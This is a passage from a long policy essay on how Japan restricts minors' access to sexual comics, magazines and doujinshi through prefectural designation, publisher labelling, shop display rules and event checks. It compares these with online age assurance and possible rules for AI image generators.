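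The "adult comic" mark followed a dispute over *Angel*, a comic that ran in a magazine from the mainstream publisher Shogakukan. A citizens' group in Wakayama attacked the comic in September 1990. Fukuoka Prefecture designated 16 comic books, and other prefectures followed. By October the serial had stopped and the collected volumes were off the market. The national government asked the trade for concrete measures, and in early 1991 the ruling party encouraged petitions for a national law.

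In *Adult Manga*, Kinsella (1999) traces the regulation of comics in these years mainly to local governments and the community and women's groups attached to them. One artist told her that no publisher had censored sexual imagery before 1990.

In August 1991 the ethics council agreed that publishers should recall any comic book a prefecture had designated and stop supplying it to shops. They could put a reprint on sale only if they corrected the problem passages and added the "adult comic" mark, with a notice that shops could not sell it to under-18s. The council then repeatedly pressed publishers to use the mark. The associations' history mentions in passing that the trade also wanted to keep a reduction in its business tax.

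Magazines got their own mark in 1996. The police had asked for restraint the year before, and petitioners wanted Tokyo to adopt a faster "emergency" form of designation. The council agreed on the mark in March, and publishers began printing it on 1 July. The city then shelved plans to have an advisory body reconsider the designation system, one of the most direct cases in this history of officials accepting a label in place of a law.

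The truce was short. In February 2000 city officials surveyed convenience stores and found adult magazines mixed in with other magazines. They announced that from August they would designate labelled magazines too, which would have removed publishers' main reason for labelling. The ethics council protested, and the city backed down. But in March 2001 the assembly passed an amendment that required stores to display designated books separately and added rules on displaying labelled ones.

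Publishers expected worse if they did nothing, so they set up the Publishing Zoning Committee that July. A lawyer chaired the committee, which brought together five trade bodies and outside experts. Reviewers at the magazine association picked out possible adult titles, and a second group of readers checked them. The committee then decided which ones needed a mark and wrote to their publishers. The trade could now overrule a publisher's own view of a borderline magazine, although the committee could only ask the publisher to add the mark.

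### Whether the publishers had a choice

The publisher Takarajimasha sued Tokyo in December 2000, claiming that designation violated freedom of expression and that the paper-band rule made it a restraint on issues not yet published. The Tokyo High Court rejected the claim in 2004. It held that the ethics council itself had agreed on the rule, and it found no evidence that the city controlled the council or designated magazines to shut them down.

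The constitutional scholar Masahiro Sogabe takes a different view in *青少年健全育成条例による有害図書類規制についての覚書*, an article on the youth ordinances. Sogabe calls Tokyo's labelling "co-regulation", in which the city sets the criteria and publishers or trade bodies apply them to particular books. Sogabe finds it hard to call this pure self-regulation because the governor can issue recommendations to publishers and name those that keep offending.

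The two positions are compatible, since the court was asking who ran the ethics council and Sogabe was describing how the rules fit together. Still, "co-regulation" describes the whole system much more accurately. Publishers wrote their own rules, but nearly always when they faced the prospect of a new law, and in 2001 they acted expressly to prevent one.

Publishers also won a formal hearing and a seat on the advisory council. In 2003 Tokyo considered automatic designation, under which the law restricts any book with enough sexual content without anyone having to review it. The chair of the ethics council warned that this would destroy the basis of self-regulation, and the city put the idea aside. Publishers had bargaining power because the city needed them to sort far more books than its own staff could read.

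No one knows how publishers would have behaved without the threat of regulation. Prefectures had been passing ordinances since 1950, before either publishers' association existed, so there is no period without that threat to use as a comparison.

### One book goes through the procedure

Suiseisha published a romance comic for women on 18 March 2026. City officials found it in a bookshop, where under-18s could easily pick it up. It was one of 97 titles they bought from bookshops and convenience stores between 24 March and 21 April, and one of three they put forward for designation, according to the minutes of the city's advisory council.

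On 28 April the officials held a hearing, which gives the trade a chance to defend a book. According to the council's papers, they heard 13 representatives of publishers, wholesalers, booksellers, second-hand dealers and convenience-store chains. Eleven thought that restricting the book by designation was unavoidable. Two disagreed, and one of them argued that the artist had masked the drawings properly and that the story contained no violence likely to lead to crime.

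The advisory council met for 49 minutes on 11 May. Its members come from the trade, parents' groups, the city assembly, universities, government agencies and the city's own staff. AFEE, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression in entertainment, complained in 2024 that none of them speaks directly for children. Members of the public had to leave before the discussion. The council examined all three books, and each member gave an opinion. Most talked about how much of the book was sexual, how well the artist had masked the drawings and whether the story involved coercion. Of the 17 people present, all but one supported designating each title.

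The city planned to publish the decision on 15 May. Its officials now call such titles "Article 8 designated books", after the relevant clause, but used to call them "unhealthy". Once the notice appears, shops may not sell the book to anyone under 18 and must wrap it and keep it apart from other stock. The city notifies bookshops, convenience stores, second-hand shops, DVD shops and manga cafés by postcard. The designation came about eight weeks after the book was published, and until then no shop risked a fine for selling it to a 15-year-old.

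The publisher pays no fine at any point. A 2004 revision of the ordinance added some pressure on repeat offenders. If Tokyo designates six of a company's titles within a year, the governor can recommend that it take action. If another designation follows within six months, the governor can name the company publicly, after giving it a chance to respond. For a magazine, the governor can recommend a label from the next issue after a single designation. No publisher reached six designations in the year before the May meeting.

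### Designation by page count

Most other prefectures also use automatic designation, which Okayama introduced in 1977. By 2006, 45 prefectures had it. In Kyoto, a book is legally harmful to minors if at least a third of its pages contain highly sexual material, and a video if such scenes last more than three minutes, according to the prefecture's leaflet for retailers. The rule applies from the day of publication, so there is no eight-week gap. Kyoto also gives legal force to recognised rating bodies' marks on videos and games. A game that one of these bodies rates unsuitable for minors counts as designated.

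The weakness is that nobody publishes a list of the books that exceed the threshold, so each shop has to identify them itself. Sogabe argues that a shop with a large stock can't do this and will drop lawful books to be safe. Sogabe treats Kinokuniya's 1999 mistake as a separate problem because a vague standard didn't cause it. Sogabe also questions why a book just below the threshold should be exempt.

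The Supreme Court upheld automatic designation in 1989, but Sogabe would abolish it in its present form. One alternative in the article is to require publishers to rate their own books, with the authorities accepting those ratings as a rule. The work would then fall to the publisher, the only company certain to know what is in the book. Tokyo currently requires publishers only to try to label their books, so this would make labelling mandatory, which publishers might well resist.

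### What went wrong with the labels

By 2001 critics were complaining that publishers treated the mark as permission to print anything in the magazines that carried it. City officials similarly objected in 2006 that magazines which publishers had sealed shut instead of labelling had become as explicit as labelled ones. Publishers replied that the seals kept minors from looking inside, and that the contents were a matter for Article 175, the obscenity law.

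The publishers had a point, because if the only aim is to keep certain material from minors, it matters little how explicit that material becomes as long as the barrier works. The complaint is stronger if labelling was also meant to restrain publishers generally, because a label removes the youth ordinance as a reason for restraint and leaves only the criminal law.

Police had already used that law against a labelled book. *Misshitsu*, a comic published by Shobunkan, carried the "adult comic" mark when police brought the 2002 obscenity case against its makers. The case ended in a fine. The mark showed shops who could buy the book, but nobody in the labelling system was responsible for checking whether it was legal to sell to adults.

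Online retailers created a different problem. In May 2014 Tokyo designated as "unhealthy" a comic that topped Amazon's Kindle comics bestseller list. Amazon removed it for adults as well as minors that same week, two days before the restrictions took effect (Ressler, 2014, *Kindle Removes Manga That Tokyo Designated as 'Unhealthy'*). The designation arguably didn't apply to the Kindle edition, since Loo (2013) had reported in *Creator* that Tokyo did not restrict e-books as it did print. In the case Loo covered, a comic's creator said that the printed volume had disappeared from bookshops because of Tokyo's ordinance, while the digital edition stayed on sale.

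Two of the titles Amazon dropped in the 2022 Tottori case came from a popular-science series that had won a Japanese science-fiction award for non-fiction. Morrissy (2022) reports in *Amazon Japan Pulls Dr. Stone Science Consultant's Book After Prefecture Designates It* that Tottori had not disclosed its reasons for designating them. 大野 adds that Tottori amended its ordinance in 2020 to cover internet sales within the prefecture. Amazon cited the designation, but Tottori said the removal was Amazon's own decision.

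Both accounts can be true. A bookshop can move a designated book to another shelf at little cost, but an online retailer would have to check every buyer's age, perhaps for just one prefecture, and may find it cheaper to delete the listing.

### An equivalent for AI providers

Suppose a hosted image generator labels its sexual output badly, so minors often see pictures that should be behind an 18+ label. Every picture shows an invented adult, so the bans on CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery don't apply.

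Tokyo's officials could not review a generator's images one by one. They bought 97 titles in about a month, whereas a generator as busy as Grok can make millions of images in that time. A regulator would instead have to designate the service, based on a sample of its images. It could open test accounts, make ordinary requests and count how many sexual images arrived without a label. This method is closer to Kyoto's page count than to Tokyo's reading of individual books, and somebody would have to choose an acceptable error rate. But it would avoid Sogabe's main objection, because the regulator would do the counting and could publish the result.

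A finding on its own might achieve little. The paper band worked because wholesalers stopped supplying shops that hadn't asked for the magazine, and a generator that sells subscriptions on its own website has no wholesaler. App stores and card companies could fill part of that role. For an open-weight model, the closest equivalent is the site that hosts the files, at least for new downloads. The closest match to the 1965 rule would be to require a service, after repeated findings, to switch off sexual output by default for everyone except adults who had asked for it and proved their age.

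The regulator would also need to specify what distributors should do. Tokyo's designation covers only sales to minors, but Amazon still stopped selling a bestseller to adults. If the regulator told an app store only that a generator was "harmful to minors", the store might remove it altogether, and other providers could conclude that refusing all sexual requests was safer than labelling the results.

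Any such designation should probably expire, because a provider can retrain its model or repair its filter within weeks, whereas a printed comic never changes. The paper-band rule lifted its restrictions after three clean results, and a similar provision would give an AI provider a reason to fix its labels quickly.

Britain already has part of this, since Ofcom can fine services within its remit that let children reach pornography. Japan's AI law still has no equivalent to designation.

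## Keeping labelled work away from minors in shops and online

A printed label can't stop a 15-year-old from opening a comic. In Japan, it is mostly shop staff who have to put the comic on the right shelf, seal it or refuse to sell it. An AI provider has no shop staff, so it needs another way to restrict access.

### Shelves, wrapping and the till

Tokyo's notice on handling these books gives shops two examples of separated display. A shop can fit dividers that project at least 10 centimetres on either side of the 18+ section and carry a sign about under-18s. Or it can group the books at a height of at least 150 centimetres, with only the spines showing and a sign where customers will see it.

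A small child can't reach a shelf at 150 centimetres, but the average 15-year-old in Japan is taller than that. The risk of being seen reaching for a marked shelf probably deters teenagers more than its height does.

Osaka makes similar methods compulsory for the books its ordinance restricts. According to Osaka Prefecture's guide to its ordinance, a shop may keep them in a screened-off area closed to under-18s, or at a staffed counter where customers can't touch them. If it uses ordinary shelves, it must first seal each copy with plastic wrapping, cord or tape at two points. It must then do one of the following:

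- leave at least 60 centimetres between that shelf and any other
- place the books between opaque dividers that project at least 10 centimetres
- shelve them at least 150 centimetres above the floor, with only the spines showing
- keep them within 5 metres of a permanently staffed spot, in direct view of the staff

Whichever method the shop chooses, staff must be able to watch the display easily. If a shop breaks these rules, the prefecture recommends a correction, then names the shop publicly, then issues an order, and the last step is a fine of up to 300,000 yen. By the end of 2006, 45 prefectures had rules on separate display, but only 21 of them had penalties, according to the publishers' associations' history.

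A shop in Osaka risks the same fine if it sells a restricted book to a minor, but the guide describes no procedure for checking a buyer's age. The guide's rules are stricter for second-hand dealers and pawnbrokers, who must ask for identification unless a customer is clearly an adult. A bookshop clerk can judge a customer's age by sight, which costs the shop almost nothing and leaves no record of who bought what, but a 17-year-old who looks older may well be able to buy the book.

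### Vending machines and the 1989 ruling

Vending machines that sold pornographic magazines spread rapidly in 1976, and anyone with coins could use them at any hour. Many of the magazines were made for the machines and weren't distributed through the ordinary wholesalers, so the ethics council's paper-band rule had little effect on them.

In response, six more prefectures adopted youth ordinances, bringing the total to 39. Every prefecture with an ordinance now restricts vending machine sales. Tokyo's police set up a juvenile section in 1976 and stepped up enforcement. In December 1978, after a parliamentary committee debated the magazines, the Prime Minister's Office asked the ethics council to promote self-regulation.

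The decisive case came from Gifu Prefecture, where a company was fined for stocking its vending machines in 1985 with magazines that the prefecture classed as harmful. The company argued that the ban violated freedom of expression, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument on 19 September 1989 and let the fine stand.

The court considered vending machines more harmful than bookshops because buyers didn't have to face a seller, could buy day or night and saw the magazines displayed in the street. It accepted that the ban also made it somewhat harder for adults to buy the magazines, but thought this was necessary to protect minors. It also defended automatic designation because an operator could sell a magazine and restock the machine before an advisory council had reviewed the title.

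The court's reasoning allows stricter rules for a seller that cannot see its customers, even if a bookshop may sell the same magazine to an adult. Much of this reasoning would apply to a hosted image generator, which is also available all night and lets users avoid the embarrassment of facing a clerk. The comparison isn't exact, because the machine the court considered in 1989 could not check age at all.

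Osaka now permits operators to stock restricted material in a vending machine if it stands in a place that the law already bars minors from entering. Anywhere else, the operator must enclose the machine behind walls, monitor it by camera around the clock and put up a sign saying so. The machine must also have a device that can read a driving licence or similar document, and it may switch on only after the check confirms that the customer is an adult.

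### Convenience stores and the sealed magazine

Convenience stores had staff, but children also shopped there, and in 2000 the stores still shelved adult magazines with other magazines. Once publishers began leaving the label off to keep their magazines in the stores, staff had no mark showing which ones to separate.

In February 2004 the Japan Franchise Association, the chains' trade body, told publishers it wanted wrapping or bands on everything unsuitable for minors. In practice the demand concerned unlabelled "grey zone" titles. Publishers proposed a cheaper method, sealing each magazine with a three-centimetre sticker across the middle of its open edge. Tokyo and the association agreed, and sealed magazines reached the shops in July. Thirty publishers took part from the start, and printers and binders helped keep the cost down.

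The compromise lasted a year, until Kanagawa Prefecture tightened its ordinance in July 2005 and the association asked for full plastic wrapping or cord. By then publishers were sealing about 170 magazines, or 18 million copies. They offered to add a second sticker on the same edge instead. Kanagawa accepted this as a model for complying with its new rules, and the association agreed to keep stocking the magazines. Publishers began using the double seal in November.

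A seal stops people from reading a magazine in the shop, but a minor can still buy it and open it at home. Publishers nevertheless came to treat the double seal as a kind of age restriction. The book and magazine publishers' associations (日本書籍出版協会・日本雑誌協会) told Tokyo in *第28期東京都青少年問題協議会答申素案「メディア社会が拡がる中での青少年の健全育成について」への意見* (2009) that publishers used it, at their own discretion, on titles not meant for minors, and that this was separate from the 18+ label.

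Tokyo had never fully accepted the substitution. When its officials complained in 2006 about the contents of sealed magazines, they also said they wanted to send the most explicit ones to the advisory council for possible designation. Sealed magazines, unlike labelled ones, had little protection from this.

The associations' history records how many magazines carried seals, but not whether fewer minors read them. The seals did keep the magazines on sale.

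The chains later dropped adult magazines altogether. Ministop stopped selling them in January 2018, and the three largest chains, 7-Eleven, FamilyMart and Lawson, had done the same by the end of August 2019. They made the change with women, families and the foreign visitors expected for the Rugby World Cup and the Tokyo Olympics in mind. Sealing the magazines did not address complaints from customers who didn't want to see the covers. No law had required the chains to stop, and adults could still buy the magazines elsewhere.

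### From the "are you 18?" button to age assurance

For years, most websites with an age limit only asked visitors to click a button or enter a date of birth. Nobody checked the answer and, unlike in a shop, nobody else could see the visitor. According to *上網前,先證明你幾歲*, an essay on age checks, Ofcom cited research in March 2026 showing that 72% of British children aged 8 to 12 used services with a minimum age of 13. The figure is for social media and games, not pornography, but it shows that self-declared ages are unreliable.

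Japan's main barrier is filtering on children's phones. A 2008 law requires mobile carriers to supply filtering software to users under 18 unless a parent declines it. 日本時事新聞's *SNS事業者に子どもへのリスク評価を義務づける案、国の部会が対象を議論 無限スクロールも候補に* (2026), which covers plans to revise the law, reports that 54.3% of parents said they had signed up for filtering when they took out or changed a phone contract for their child, and 30.7% said they had not. The government's Children and Families Agency acknowledges that filtering no longer works well enough now that children use so many different apps.

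Japan has also long required dating sites to confirm that users are adults, either from a document such as a driving licence or by having them agree to pay by a method children normally can't use, such as a credit card. Osaka's guide describes both methods.

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography, including AI tools that generate pornographic pictures, to use "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom judges a method by whether it is accurate, hard to fool, reliable and fair to different groups, but has set no maximum error rate. It has ruled out self-declaration and debit cards, which under-18s can hold. As passed in 2023, the Act's rules for pornography that a service publishes itself do not cover text on its own, so an erotic chatbot can fall outside a duty that a picture generator has to meet.

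Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The penalties apply to platforms, not to children or parents. Since March 2026, separate industry codes on sexual material have required age checks by pornography services and by AI companion chatbots that can produce sexually explicit material.

The table sets out the main methods.

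| Method | What the user provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A click or a date of birth | Anyone can lie |
| Identity document, often with a selfie | Name, face and date of birth | Sensitive data; some adults have no document |
| Facial age estimation | A photo or short video | Unreliable close to the age limit |
| Credit card | Card details | Excludes adults without a card; children can borrow one |
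| Mobile carrier's records | A phone number | A parent may hold the contract |
| Behaviour on the account | Nothing new | Depends on guesswork and continuous analysis of use |

### Errors, privacy and evasion

Facial age estimation judges age by appearance, as a shop clerk does, and has the same trouble with people close to 18. In tests published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024, the best program's estimates from visa photographs were off by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in a comparable test ten years earlier.

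An age estimate that is three years too high can make a 16-year-old pass as an adult. A service can reduce this risk by requiring proof of age from anyone who appears to be under, say, 25. Fewer minors then get through, but many adults in their early twenties have to provide identification.

OpenAI's ChatGPT estimates users' ages from their behaviour. The company began rolling out this feature on its consumer plans in January 2026, according to Panzer's (2026) *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. Since August, OpenAI has placed people who give their age as 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, in a separate version for teenagers, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. This version limits sexual and violent material and romantic role-play, among other things.

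ChatGPT's age-detection system uses what a person usually talks about, when and how often they use ChatGPT, and how old the account is. It can place someone in the teenagers' version even if they entered an adult's date of birth. Adults placed there by mistake can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026).

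That appeal corrects only the mistake of giving an adult the teenagers' version. Teenagers whom the system takes for adults have no reason to complain, and hardly any would report the error. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one stage classed about 12% of minors as adults. The figure comes from development and may no longer hold.

The number of adults matters too. Suppose a service has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its system misclassifies 5% of each group. It would let 5,000 minors through and restrict 45,000 adults. The provider could reduce either number by changing how cautious the system is, but that would increase the other.

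Online age checks also create records that shop clerks never kept. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers had broken into a company that handled its customer support and might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some of those users had sent the documents to appeal against age decisions. A leak from a service that makes sexual pictures could be worse, because it might connect people's names to what they had asked to see.

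A checking company can avoid much of this by telling the service only that a user is over 18. Japan's working group on the subject has considered a similar approach, in which a service receives an age band instead of a date of birth. The checking company still sees the document, at least briefly, so users have to trust it to delete the data.

People evade age checks by borrowing an adult's account or document, or by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. VPN apps rose to the top of British download charts within days of the July 2025 deadline. Some of those users were certainly adults who didn't want to show identification, so the rise is a poor measure of how many children evaded the checks.

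Strict checks can also drive users to worse services, as members of the Japanese group warned. One member suggested a gentler approach, in which every unverified user gets the full set of protections until they prove they are an adult. An image generator that did this would turn sexual output off by default, and users who didn't want it would not have to show a document. An age check cannot be enforced on an open-weight model running on a teenager's own computer.

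### Which AI companies offer an adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic material for adults who had verified their age. Another executive, Fidji Simo, expected the feature in the first quarter of 2026, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* reports that, after a delay, a spokesperson said OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right.

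In March, after two delays, OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan for an erotic ChatGPT. Staff, advisers and investors had objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

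Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot* reports that even the shelved version would have been text-only, with explicit images, audio and video off limits to verified adults. Because that version was shelved, OpenAI has an age check but no 18+ section, and uses the check to give teenagers a more restricted service. The convenience chains similarly worked for years on how to sell a lawful product to adults, then decided not to sell it.

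xAI took the opposite approach. It added a "spicy" setting for sexual material to Grok's image and video tool in August 2025. At launch, users only had to give a year of birth, with no proof. The limits that xAI announced in January 2026 were mainly about pictures of real people, so they did not settle how it should check the age of someone asking for a picture of an invented adult.

Smaller companies sell sexual conversation through companion apps, in which users talk to an invented character. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, one such app, 5 million euros, partly because it had no effective way to check users' ages. As with magazines, when the largest distributor refuses to sell sexual material, smaller sellers remain, and they may have less money for age checks and more to lose by turning customers away.

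### Japan's plans for online services

Japan is preparing to replace self-declaration of age on social media. In June 2026, a communications ministry panel called for stricter age checks but considered a blanket age limit "undesirable", according to Asia News Network's *Panel proposes stricter age verification for social media to protect children* (2026).

A second panel, at the Children and Families Agency, reached much the same position on 7 December. Its outline would require social media companies to check ages accurately, with fines for serious violations. The companies could use the identity cards issued to most residents, or the information mobile carriers collect when customers sign contracts. The Straits Times' *Japan to forgo age limits on social media but require safeguards* (2026) reports that the panel will finish its report later in December and that the government plans to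 submit a bill in 2027.

Larger services would have to assess the risks they pose to children and publish the results, while smaller ones would only have to make their best efforts. すまほん!!'s *SNSの年齢確認、自己申告では済まなくなる。マイナカードやOSの機能が候補に* (2026) points out that the companies would have to check adults' ages too, because they can't otherwise tell which users are children.

Under proposals put to the panel in November, officials would judge whether a company had followed a proper process rather than hold it liable for every failure. If the process was inadequate, they would first recommend changes, and would penalise the company only if it had no good reason for failing to make them. Tokyo's ordinance treats publishers similarly, but has no fine for them at the end of the process.

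An image generator could still fall outside these duties. In October, officials proposed covering sufficiently large services that children are likely to use and that have at least one potentially risky feature, such as endless scrolling or personalised recommendations. The services would also have to let users interact through posts or messages. X would probably qualify, but a website where people make pictures without interacting would not. Some panel members thought the definition too narrow, while the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, wanted the law limited to services that need it.

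The panel also discussed chatbots, which many Japanese children use. Members thought that rules for chatbots were urgent, but that chatbots differed enough from social media to need a separate framework. The outline of 7 December reportedly covers social media companies and makers of phone operating systems.

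## Checking self-published work at printers and doujin events

A circle that makes a hundred copies of a comic usually needs a printer and a table at an event, so printers and event organisers can check its work even though no wholesaler does. Comiket's organisers began checking the works on sale in 1991, and in 2007 a group of printers announced common rules for sexual doujinshi. These checks brought self-publishing amateurs under rules similar to those publishers had accepted.

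### How Comiket lost its hall

Comiket moved to Makuhari Messe, a convention centre in Chiba Prefecture, at the end of 1989. A year later it drew more than 250,000 visitors. In 1991 police raided shops that sold doujinshi, while prefectures were designating commercial comics and publishers were agreeing on the "adult comic" mark.

Makuhari Messe then refused to rent its halls to Comiket because of the controversy over "harmful comics", according to a chronology in Comiket's *コミックマーケット 108 サークル参加申込書セット*, the application pack for August 2026. The organisers hurriedly moved back to Harumi, a Tokyo exhibition ground, and started checking works at that event. The chronology leaves out the police raids, so it is unclear how much they influenced the hall's decision.

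A prosecutor has to prove that a particular book is obscene to convict its seller, but a hall's managers can decline an event's booking without proving anything. Their refusal affects a circle that writes about railways as much as the one whose comic caused the trouble, so after 1991 the organisers had good reason to check everyone's books.

### The printers' rules of 2007

In May 2007 Japan's national federation of parent-teacher associations published a poll listing the magazines that parents didn't want their children to read. In June authorities in Osaka and Kyoto flagged adult manga whose covers gave no indication of their contents. Loo's *Printer Group Require Adult Dōjinshi to Label Contents* reports that the Japan Doujin-shi Printing Group, which represented 29 printers around the country, then issued guidelines for customers with sexual material.

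The guidelines required an 18+ mark on the cover to alert buyers and sellers. The book also had to list the circle's name and contact details, the release date and the printer, so that a parent or official could trace an offending book to the people who had made it. This also gave the printer a reason to be careful, since its name would appear in any book it had failed to check.

As Loo describes them, neither complaint was specifically about doujinshi. The printers seem to have acted before the pressure reached their own customers, much as the magazine publishers had in 2001.

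A printer can enforce such a rule by refusing the job, which is a serious threat to a circle with an event in three weeks. But the group did not include every printer, and a circle could still photocopy its book or sell the work on disc. The event organisers' own checks also cover those works.

### Applying for a table

A circle has to identify itself to Comiket months before it brings its book to the event. For the event of 15–16 August 2026, online applications closed on 4 March. The person responsible had to give their real name, home address and a daytime telephone number. If someone applies by post under a pen name or another person's name, Comiket confiscates the whole application. It doesn't accept post office boxes or forwarding addresses, and it tells applicants to put a nameplate on their home and a lock on their letterbox.

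Artists don't have to reveal any of this to their readers, so a circle can stay anonymous to the public even though the event's organisers can identify it. The catalogue lists a pen name of the artist's choice, and the organisers keep any other pen names private.

Artists abroad face a higher barrier because the Comic Market Committee requires applicants to have a postal address in Japan and to be reachable there by telephone in Japanese. This excludes many law-abiding foreigners, but it also means the organisers rarely have to pursue anyone overseas.

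The form asks the circle to describe what it plans to sell in as much detail as possible, without euphemisms or blanked-out words. Comiket uses the answer to place the circle near others selling similar works, which gives visitors some idea of which aisles to avoid. In Ogi's (2023) *Interviewing Yamaguchi Takashi*, a lawyer on Comiket's volunteer staff recalls that when the event ran for three days, the third day was the main one for men's sexual comics. Grouping makes the sexual works easier for staff to find, but it doesn't keep a determined 15-year-old away.

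Tables are scarce, which strengthens the organisers' position. Circles applied for more than 30,000 spaces at the December 2025 event, and many lost in the lottery, according to the event's catalogue (Comiket, 2025). A circle that cheats in its application forfeits any table it has won, and plenty of others would take the space.

### The sample copy and the stop card

On the morning of the event, each circle must register before it can sell anything. It hands over one copy of every work that is new to Comiket, even if the work itself is old. The rule covers discs, calendars and card games as well as books. Other merchandise is usually exempt, but staff look at it during registration and can demand a sample if they think it unsuitable.

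Registration for August 2026 was due to run from 8:00 to 10:00, ending half an hour before the doors opened. The December 2025 event had about 12,000 circles. To register that many in one morning, staff would have to process about a hundred a minute across the halls. Comiket has about 3,000 volunteers on duty, but they also manage queues, changing rooms and first aid. At that speed, most inspectors can probably do little more than leaf through a book.

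In the interview with Ogi, the lawyer, Takashi Yamaguchi, says that apart from obvious art, the working test for obscenity under Article 175 is whether realistic genitals are visible. Yamaguchi was speaking personally, not for Comiket, and had defended the publisher of *Misshitsu*, the labelled comic in the 2002 obscenity case. He prefers this crude test to having judges weigh a work's artistic value. Volunteers can also apply it without reading the story, although their approval doesn't bind a court.

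If staff need to examine a work further or see a fire hazard, they can stop a circle's sales by giving it a yellow or red card. Circles agree in advance to let the organisers decide how to handle unusual works and rule breaches. The manual describes no appeal, and a later ruling would be of little use to a circle that had lost its only day of sales.

Staff continue checking the works on sale after the doors open by patrolling the halls. Comiket also asks circles to avoid extremely provocative posters because everyone walking past can see them. Staff can have a poster taken down even when the book it advertises stays on sale.

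Checks at the point of sale depend on the seller. The organisers' manual makes circles responsible for their own conduct on the day. It sets no rule on 18+ marks or buyers' ages, and leaves the detailed rules for sellers to a separate document, the *Comiket Appeal*. Minors do attend, since children of middle-school age and younger get in free with an adult who has a ticket.

Comiket has kept about three million sample copies, going back to the first event in 1975. A library in Tokyo named after Yoshihiro Yonezawa, who led Comiket for many years, lets visitors read the copies from the most recent event. The archive exists mainly to preserve the works, but it also lets the organisers check what a circle sold if someone complains afterwards.

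Other events work similarly. Comitia, a market for self-published comics, had room for about 4,800 circles in February 2026 and received about 5,600 applications. Its guide for circles, *155参加案内書*, includes exhibiting guidelines and a call for volunteers to patrol the hall. Each circle also receives stickers for its sample copies.

The August 2026 manual gives no figure for how many works Comiket stops. Even a full count of the cards would be hard to interpret, because staff also use them for fire safety. A low count could mean that circles follow the rules or that hurried inspectors miss violations.

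Comiket's survival is better evidence, but only that the checks have satisfied the halls. The chronology records no other hall refusing the event over sexual comics since 1991, and its attendance later tripled. Neither fact shows how often a 16-year-old manages to buy an 18+ book.

### Three levels of separation in Tokyo's public halls

Some of Tokyo's public venues tell organisers how to separate sexual works. One venue's guidance, Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *18 歳未満禁止の展示物・販売物の取り扱いについて*, requires an R18 mark or similar notice on every restricted item. Further precautions depend on how many of the exhibitors bring such items.

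| Exhibitors with 18+ works | What has to happen | Who checks ages |
|---|---|---|
| A few | Sellers wrap or tie each item and display it apart from other goods | The seller, face to face |
| A substantial share | Organisers put the works in a closed area with a warning sign | Staff at the entrance to the area, using identity documents |
| The whole event | Organisers bar under-18s and put up a sign at the door | Staff at the door, using identity documents |

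Staff at an adults-only event must check people again when they return, but a wristband can speed this up. The guidance sets no percentages, and the venue decides borderline cases with the organiser.

Counting exhibitors is much easier than counting books, and the organiser can do it from the application forms. The count can mislead because a circle with one 18+ title counts as much as a circle with thirty, but it gives a fair idea of how many sellers would have to check ages. A handful of sellers can do this reliably, but two hundred busy amateurs probably can't, so it makes sense to check ages at an entrance instead.

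The Tokyo Metropolitan Industrial Trade Center is stricter. In its *同人誌展示即売会等の留意事項*, a closed area or an adults-only event is the norm, and wrapping is an option only when there are few restricted works. The organiser must:

- describe the event in detail when applying, and show the centre any announcement before recruiting exhibitors
- submit a plan for protecting minors at least 60 days ahead
- collect written consent to the rules from every exhibitor
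- check every item before opening, including its label and wrapping, and report the result
- send staff round the hall during the event and report what they find

The centre can cancel an approved booking or stop an event under way. It also asks organisers at its Taito hall to combine age checks with a closed area or a ban on minors.

Doujin events have little bargaining power with the centre, because it exists to promote trade and industry and rents them only leftover space. Its managers should also know from the required reports how often organisers find unlabelled works. If they published those figures, outsiders could judge how well the checks work much better than they can from the fact that Comiket has survived.

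These documents apply only to their own venues, not to Tokyo Big Sight, where Comiket takes place. Comiket admits minors to an event where sexual works are sold, on a scale that the trade centre would probably not accept. Organisers can choose between halls, so the strictest hall's rules don't automatically apply to everyone.

### What the checks depend on

Event checks work partly because the organisers know who the makers are. If a circle ignores a warning, the organisers can refuse its next application, and knowing the makers' real names makes it harder for the circle to return under a new pen name.

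These checks also depend on the work staying the same after it is inspected, as a printed comic does. Comiket's organisers distinguish books from cosplay, in which visitors dress as characters, on this basis. Staff patrol to check the books, but a costume can look quite different depending on how the wearer moves. Comiket explains that its staff can't watch every cosplayer all the time and don't want to, so it asks cosplayers and photographers to restrain one another.

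Circles also have few places to sell. Specialist shops and websites offer alternatives, but a circle that loses its table at Comiket can't easily find another event with 100,000 visitors a day. Printers depend on the same events, and many deliver books straight to the hall.

Finally, one reckless circle can hurt all the others. Comiket insists that it has no customers, only participants who share responsibility for the event, and after 1991 everyone knew that a scandal could lose them the hall. People at neighbouring tables can see what a circle is selling, so they have both the opportunity and a reason to speak up.

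Because the risk is shared, a nervous venue operator can exclude people who have done nothing wrong as effectively as it can exclude obscene books. In 2012 someone sent threats over *Kuroko's Basketball*, a popular sports manga. Under strong pressure from the police and the venue, the organisers asked circles with works based on the series to stay away, though those circles hadn't made the threats. The 2025 catalogue calls this a bitter episode.

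Yamaguchi also argues in the interview with Ogi that organisers shouldn't restrict works for offending people, since this lets the most sensitive readers set the limit for everyone. But he accepts that free expression may have to give way when a work violates the rights of specific people. On that view, an event has much better grounds for refusing a fake nude of a real woman than a distasteful drawing of a fictional one.

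### AI-made works at doujin events

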